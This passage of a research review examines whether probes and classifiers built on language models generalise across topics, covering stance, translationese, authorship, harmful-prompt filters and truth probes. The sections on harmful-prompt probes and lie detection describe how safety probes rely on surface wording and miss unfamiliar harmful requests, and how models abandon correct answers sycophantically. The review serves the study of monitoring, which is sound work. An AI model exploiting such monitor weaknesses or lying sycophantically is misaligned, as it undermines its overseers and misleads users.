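### Fine-tuning within and across topics

Fine-tuning the whole model on stance raised the average score on new topics across five models to 56.3, compared with 43.8 for probes on the frozen embeddings. The gap between familiar and new topics also narrowed, from 13.0 to 10.0 points. BART did best on new topics, with 61.9.

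The researchers then repeated the dependency, part-of-speech and named-entity probes on the fine-tuned models. Scores fell by an average of 20.4 points after within-topic fine-tuning and 17.1 after cross-topic fine-tuning.

| Model | Change in probe scores, fine-tuned within topics | Change in probe scores, fine-tuned across topics |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | −30.8 | −15.8 |
| BART | −17.8 | −18.6 |
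| BERT | −10.4 | −8.2 |
| DeBERTa | −15.8 | −19.5 |
| RoBERTa | −27.2 | −23.5 |

Waldis and colleagues conclude that within-topic fine-tuning erases more linguistic information than cross-topic fine-tuning, but this conclusion depends on including ALBERT. Without ALBERT, the average losses are 17.8 and 17.5 points, and two of the four remaining models lost more after cross-topic fine-tuning. ALBERT may be a special case because its layers share weights, so changing one layer changes them all.

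There is better evidence that both kinds of fine-tuning made grammatical information harder to recover. Probe scores fell most for part of speech, by about 30 points on average, though some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Fine-tuning models for stance may also make them less precise about topic. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tests models that search for arguments supporting or attacking a claim. Before fine-tuning, deleting the verb that specified the stance had almost no effect on which arguments the models rated as similar to the query. Fine-tuning made the models respond to these verbs but also made them less precise about the subject of the claim.

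### Topics from queries and topics from word counts

Two definitions of topic can divide the same sentences differently. Suppose a gun control argument contains the sentence "Congress passed the law in 1994" and a marijuana argument contains "Congress passed the law in 1937". If topics are defined by query, the two sentences belong to different topics. Latent semantic indexing, the method that Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher used, would probably group them together because they share nearly all their words. It might also separate gun control arguments about hunting from those about school shootings, although one query covers both.

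The test sentences for a new query can include many kinds that were already in the probe's training data. A topic model separates topics by vocabulary, so generalising between them should usually be harder. Results also depend on how closely related the queries are. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021), in *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, found that argument classifiers generalised only to closely related topics. With just eight debates, a different selection could therefore change the result considerably.

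Uneven label distribution across topics also affects the two scores differently. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher calculated each AUC within a single topic, so it made no difference whether one topic had more idioms than another. Waldis and colleagues tested on several topics at once, so a label that was more common in some topics, such as money, could produce most of a gap. A fair comparison of the two definitions would require the same sentences, probe, amount of training data and score.

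### Cross-topic probing of recent models

The closest recent counterpart uses a third definition, in which a language model assigns the topics. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B many pairs of tasks and recorded which task in each pair the model chose to complete. They calculated a preference score for every task from these choices and trained a linear probe to predict it. They then held out each of 14 topics in turn, such as maths, coding and fiction.

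The correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained probes on a separate model's embeddings of the task text. The baseline probes did worse, by a wider margin on unseen topics, so a description of the task does not seem to explain the whole result. But they calculated the correlation on pooled predictions for all 14 topics. A probe could score well by predicting that the model prefers one topic to another, even if it ranked tasks poorly within each topic. Calculating the correlation separately for each topic would test this.

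Other probes transfer much less well. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) used probes to predict language learners' proficiency from 6,049 essays in seven languages. Agreement with the official ratings (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) averaged 0.587 on essays from collections used in training and 0.379 on essays from a held-out collection. The probes' lead over a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Larger models did not reliably help. Topic is only one possible cause of the drop, because the collections also differ in language, type of exercise and method of rating.

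*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to detect ungrammatical sentences and tested them on other types of grammatical error. The probes were more accurate on the type they had trained on, but this advantage was greatest in small and medium-sized models. Waldis and colleagues found the opposite relationship with size, mainly because of stance. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that grammaticality probes trained on English also worked to some extent in other languages, and that they did not merely detect implausible meanings. Neither study varied topic directly, but both suggest that grammar probes can transfer well in newer models.

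When a probe fails on new data, the embeddings may lack the information, or the probe may have learned the wrong rule. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for whether a model's answer is correct transferred poorly between tasks, and that probes trained on different tasks had little in common. Training a new probe on the new data can help identify the cause of a failure. Waldis and colleagues' within-topic condition does this. Probes trained on other arguments from the test topics scored 11 points higher on stance than probes trained on other debates. The embeddings therefore contained useful cues to stance in each debate, but the probes trained on other debates did not learn to use them.

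In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to true and false statements in ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They altered the statements with typos, unusual word order or translation, then trained and tested probes on the altered versions. Performance still fell as the wording became less typical of the models' training text, so the decline cannot be fully explained by probes failing to transfer from the original wording. However, typos can split words into unfamiliar pieces, as happened with the Jabberwocky sentences. The decline was smaller for marketing and sociology than for history, and the amount of training text on each subject did not explain the difference.

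## Topic and wording shortcuts in classifiers built on language models

Like probes for stance, classifiers with practical uses can fail when the topic changes. These include classifiers that detect translated text, identify authors, flag harmful prompts or judge whether statements are true. Topic alone should not determine any of these labels, but topic or wording often predicts them in the data researchers have collected.

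### Translated text and the topic floor

Translations differ subtly from texts originally written in the same language, for example because the source language influences the phrasing. Linguists call these differences translationese. BERT-based classifiers can detect translations with over 90% accuracy, but Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues found in 2022 that place names were partly responsible. Their data came from German records of European Parliament debates, half originally German and half translated from Spanish. The translations mentioned Spanish places, so "Barcelona" was a good clue to the label, although it has nothing to do with how translators write.

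Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, used 42,000 paragraphs of this kind to measure how well topic predicts the label when nobody knows in advance which topics matter. They sorted the paragraphs with two topic models, LDA and BERTopic, which groups texts by their embeddings. For each topic, they computed

alignment = paragraphs with the topic's more common label / all paragraphs in the topic

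and averaged the results, giving larger topics more weight. The average is the accuracy of a classifier that always chooses the more common label in a paragraph's topic. Research on clustering calls the same quantity purity. Suppose there are 100 paragraphs on two topics:

| Topic | Original | Translated | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 24 | 36 | 0.60 |
| Railways | 26 | 14 | 0.65 |

Labelling every fishing paragraph "translated" and every railway paragraph "original" is correct for 36 + 26 = 62 of the 100 paragraphs, so the overall alignment is 0.62. Alignment directly measures how well topic predicts the label, unlike Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's entropy check.

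On the real data, alignment was between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on the topic model and the number of topics. Borah and colleagues call the highest value the "topic floor", by analogy with the noise floor in electronics. They recommend using 0.62 instead of 0.5 as the baseline, because a classifier that scores lower might be detecting only topic.

Borah and colleagues also describe 0.62 as an upper bound on how well topic can predict the label, but it could be too high or too low. Alignment rises with the number of topics even if the topics are meaningless. With 207 topics, the number BERTopic found, random groups of equal size would score about 0.53, and giving every paragraph its own topic would score 1. Some topics might also reflect real translationese, as they acknowledge, since LDA could group paragraphs by verb forms that translators prefer. The figure could be too low because the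 measure uses only the strongest topic in each paragraph, and a classifier that combined several weaker ones might exceed 0.62.

A classifier that beats the floor may still use topic for some of its answers. Borah and colleagues therefore replaced the names of people, places and organisations with tags such as "[LOC]" and fine-tuned BERT again. Accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. They conclude that names explain only a small part of BERT's success, but the masking was incomplete. The program that located the names found only 42% of them in a hand-labelled sample, and fragments such as "alpen" still influenced the classifier.

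A stricter version replaced every word with its part of speech. A smaller BERT pretrained on Wikipedia text in the same format reached 78%. Place names cannot explain this score, so the order and frequency of parts of speech must differ between originals and translations. Topic cannot explain all of the 11-point drop from 89%, because words also contain real signs of translation. With names masked, past-tense forms typical of written German were among the strongest cues for "translated", which makes sense if translators turned speeches into more formal prose.

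### Authorship and overlapping topics

In authorship verification, a classifier decides whether two texts have the same author. People often return to the same subjects, so researchers usually test these classifiers on topics that were absent from the training data. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, point out that two topics can have different labels but similar content. In the fan fiction they studied, a story's topic is the original work it borrows from. A random split could put "X-Men: Evolution" in the training data and "X-Men: The Movie" in the test data, which they call topic leakage.

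They reduce it by choosing a set of dissimilar topics before splitting the data:

1. Average the embeddings of all the texts on a topic to get one vector per topic.
2. Start with the topic that is least similar to all the others on average.
3. Give every remaining topic a leakage score, which is its mean similarity to the chosen topics multiplied by its highest similarity to any of them.
4. Add the topic with the lowest score, recalculate and repeat until there are enough topics. Discard the rest.

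The highest similarity matters because an average can hide a near-duplicate. If one candidate has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the chosen topics and another has 0.6 and 0.6, both average 0.6, but their leakage scores are 0.54 and 0.36, so the method selects the second.

Sawatphol and colleagues compared 70 topics chosen this way with random sets of 70. One of their five classifiers was designed to rely on topic and received texts without their most frequent words, which left mostly content words. The scores are averages of four performance measures, and a perfect score is 1.

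| Classifier | Random topics | Dissimilar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Short character sequences | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Text compression | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| LUAR, a fine-tuned transformer | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Content words only | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| O2D2, a recurrent network | 0.671 | 0.648 |

The ranking of the five classifiers was also more consistent across test splits with dissimilar topics, where the average rank correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the random sets. Sawatphol and colleagues suggest using the difference between a classifier's two scores to test its reliance on topic.

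This test is probably not very sensitive, because even the classifier designed to rely on topic lost only 0.022. Some leakage remained, since the most similar training and test topics still had a similarity of 0.87. Choice of content words may also be part of an author's style. The loss may also be small because the method controls the overlap between training and test data but not the topics within each pair of texts. If two stories by one author share a subject more often than two stories by different authors, comparing their content words will work on new topics too.

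The method also uses less data because it discards most topics. Merging those topics with their nearest neighbours instead kept more text but lowered the average rank correlation from 0.915 to 0.890.

### Probes that detect harmful prompts

Some developers have proposed probes as safety filters that read a language model's embedding of a prompt and flag harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained such probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest model of each family. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones.

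| Model | Harmful training data | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
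| Qwen2.5, 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The probes classified most prompts from unfamiliar collections as harmless, whether or not they were, so as filters they would have missed most of the harmful requests. But accuracy depends on the threshold between the two labels. A probe could score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones and still label nearly all prompts harmless because its threshold is too high. Reporting the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, would show whether the probes could no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones or only needed a different threshold.

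Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers on n-grams, which are single words or sequences of neighbouring words. On familiar data, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes may also rely on surface patterns.

The comparison proves that wording is enough to separate these particular collections, so a near-perfect score is no evidence that a probe detects harmfulness. But the comparison doesn't prove that the probe uses the same words as the baseline, because a probe that detected harmfulness would also score close to 100%. To tell whether a probe relies on wording or harmfulness, a researcher needs prompts on which the two would give different answers, as HANS provides for inference. Wang and colleagues compared the probe with naive Bayes only on familiar data. Running naive Bayes on HarmBench and AdvBench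 would also have helped, since similar errors on the same prompts would suggest that the two methods use similar cues.

In their next experiment, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged most of these prompts as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had therefore learned to associate a certain way of asking with harm. They also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained words such as "kill", as in "How to kill a Python process".

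The models may still be able to recognise harmful requests. When the researchers asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, accuracy was at least 96.5% on all four collections tested. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns, because other types of classifier and other layers gave similar results. But each of their training sets combined one harmless collection with one harmful one, so the source of a prompt always predicted its label. They did not test whether a probe would do better if trained on many collections, or on harmful and harmless prompts with the same structure.

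### Truth and deception across topics

Studies of truth probes suggest that varied training data can help. These probes predict from a model's embeddings whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. Several 2026 studies tested them on new subjects and new kinds of falsehood, with very different results.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a shortcut in early layers. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

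A probe that detects only whether two words are associated would fail in this way. "Paris is in France" is true and combines related words. "Paris is not in France" combines the same words but is false, while "Paris is not in Japan" is true but combines less closely related ones. Such a probe would get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits the earlier evidence that language models learn co-occurrence easily.

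Changing the subject matter alone seems to cause fewer problems. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on the honest and false answers of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Probes trained on one of three subjects (geography, science and history) reached an AUC of 1.000 on the others. However, the test had only 12 facts per subject. The answers also all had the same format, so the probes might have detected some feature of how the model produced its false answers. The study leaves transfer between formats to future work.

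Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran a much larger test on Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. They used five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one kind scored above 0.95 on new examples of it and generalised well to the other four. They largely failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on two datasets that define lying differently:

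- In the sycophancy dataset, the model counts as lying when it abandons its original answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with the user.
- In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie.

The second failure is partly a matter of definition, because a probe that perfectly detected factual truth would give the wrong answer whenever a true statement counts as a lie. The sycophancy result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use probes as lie detectors, because the model switches away from an answer it had previously selected.

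Probes can also fail to transfer between ordinary question datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. New probes trained on each of those datasets had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.96, so the embeddings did contain information about correctness, but the original probes, as with stance, had learned a rule that did not transfer.

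Training on several datasets at once helped in both studies. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it raised transfer by 23 to 42 points for versions of Qwen2, Mistral and Llama on two of the datasets, but by at most about 5 points for GPT-2 models. Ying and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all their domains performed about as well as separate probes for each. They conclude that the model has both general and domain-specific directions for truth, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. But their combined probe was trained on examples from every domain, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie.

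They also asked whether the directions of two probes predict how well one will work on the other's data. The usual cosine similarity treats all directions in the embedding equally. They replaced it with a version that gives more weight to directions in which the data vary:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose that a is (1, 3) and b is (1, −3), and that the two numbers in the embedding are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so the probes seem to be opposed. The weighted similarity is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes agree about the number that varies most.

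The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity. It helps explain why probes transfer, but it is less useful for predicting whether a probe will work on a new domain, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that domain.

### Sentence templates as a clue to the subject

A model can also use a sentence's form as a shortcut to its topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. If most geography questions in the training data follow one template, a model might learn to give a geographical answer to any question that follows that template, whatever the question means.

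To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact links two entities, such as Paris and France, and belongs to a type of relation, such as "country" or "genre". Each type had its own template, with neutral wording such as "Paris has a fundamental association with France", so that the vocabulary would not reveal the type.

The researchers then varied the wording of the prompts. They also combined entities from one domain with a template from another, for example by inserting a place into the template for genres. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with the usual template and then with one from another domain. The examples illustrate the changes with a simpler question.

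| Wording | Example | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | "Where is Paris located?" | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | "Where is Paris undefined?" | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

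Using a template from another domain with the training wording roughly halved performance, and larger models were no more robust. Replacing words with their antonyms had little effect when the template was the usual one. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models link syntax to domain and that this link can override meaning.

Accuracy collapsed on the random-word prompts even though they have exactly the same sequence of parts of speech as the training wording, which casts doubt on the role of syntax. The synonym and antonym versions keep some of the original words in place, so the models may have recognised a familiar phrase rather than a grammatical pattern.

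The neutral wording is also ambiguous. "Paris has an association with" could lead to "France", "Europe" or the name of a founder, and the template may be the only sign of which answer is expected. In that case, a model that answers a genre template with a genre has learned the training data correctly, even though Shaib and colleagues count the answer as wrong.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models without further training. The task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, and a template counted as in-domain for an example if the model had answered correctly with it. Changing from in-domain to cross-domain templates lowered accuracy on synonym prompts from 85% to 48% for OLMo 2 7B and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 33%. Selecting templates this way could produce a drop by itself, because a model that happened to do well with one phrasing would probably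 also do well with its synonyms. Shaib and colleagues caution that only OLMo's training data are known to include the task, and they report that templates can also affect whether a model refuses a request.

### Checks for topic and wording shortcuts

The most direct check for reliance on topic is to test a classifier on topics absent from its training data, but this needs a control with the same amount of training data. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) applies this check to authorship on Reddit, treating each discussion forum as a topic. It compares results on unfamiliar forums with those from a random split that has the same number of documents per author. With the random split, the correct author was among the top eight candidates 75.1% of the time. The rate was lower on unfamiliar forums, but the study describes the drop as modest and concludes that its method does not rely only on topic.

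A drop can also occur because the new data contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing a probe's score between a floor, which is what simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, the share of variation that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score went from 78% to 82% of the way from floor to ceiling, so it did no worse than before relative to what was possible. For a topic test, a classifier that uses only words could provide the floor, and a new classifier trained on the unfamiliar topic would give a rough estimate of the ceiling.

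A word-only or topic-only baseline shows how much a classifier could achieve without using the property of interest. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to name an author of each of 34 recent research papers. It named one for 12% of the papers when given only five keywords, for 53% when given the title and abstract, and for a higher share when given the full text. Titles and abstracts carry their authors' style as well as the topic, so the 53% doesn't measure topic alone.

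*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) avoids this problem by having a language model write new abstracts from outlines of the originals, without imitating the authors. A style classifier correctly labeled 53.2% of the real texts. It also correctly labeled 31.0% of the neutral versions, far more than chance. The study therefore treats 31.0% as the score achievable from content alone.

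Matched pairs control for topic instead of estimating its effect. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025) uses pairs of transcripts in which either one speaker discusses two different topics or two speakers discuss the same topic. A system that only compares topics will get both kinds of pairs wrong. In the hardest version, the two speakers come from the same conversation.

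Parallel texts allow even closer matching. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify which of two English Bible translations a passage came from. They varied the proportion of passages that appeared in both translations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Tested on different passages per translation | Tested on the same passages in both |
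|---|---|---|
| Different passages per translation | 94.9 | 55.3 |
| The same passages in both | 87.4 | 86.7 |

The classifier with the highest score had learned mostly content, and it did little better than guessing when content no longer predicted the translation. Training on matched passages gave a lower score that held up in both tests. It also made content harder to recover from the classifier's internal vectors. A probe that used these vectors to match passages across translations was right more than 70% of the time when the classifier had been trained on different passages from each translation, and less than 10% of the time when it had been trained on the same passages.

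Masking is useful when researchers can identify the suspicious words, such as place names, but they need to decide whether to mask the training data as well. Masking only the test data shows how much an existing classifier relies on those words, although the unfamiliar tags may also lower its accuracy. Masking both shows how well a new classifier can do without them. On translated text, Borah and colleagues got 90% accuracy with only the test data masked and 89% with both masked.
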